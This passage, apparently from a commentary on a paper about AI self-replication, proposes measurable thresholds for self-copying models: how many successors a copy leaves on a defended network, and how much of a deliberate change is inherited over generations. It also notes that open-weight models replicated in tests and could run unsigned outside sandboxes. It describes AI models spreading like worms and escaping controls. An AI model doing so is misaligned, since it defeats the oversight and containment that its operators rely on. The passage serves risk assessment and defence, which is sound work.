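Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules without numbers. Two quantities would help to set such thresholds. The first is the average number of successors that a copy leaves on a defended network, which has to stay below one for the line to die out. The second is the share of a deliberate change in one copy that survives in its descendants after several generations, which Vo and colleagues have already measured for a preference for owls. If little of the change survived, the system could still spread like an ordinary worm, but defenders wouldn't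 have to expect it to adapt through inherited changes.

Signatures and logs also constrain only the people who use them. All the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests have published weights, and someone who has downloaded them can run an unsigned variant outside any sandbox. Developers of such models would have to apply the thresholds before publishing the weights, and test what the models can do with their safeguards removed.
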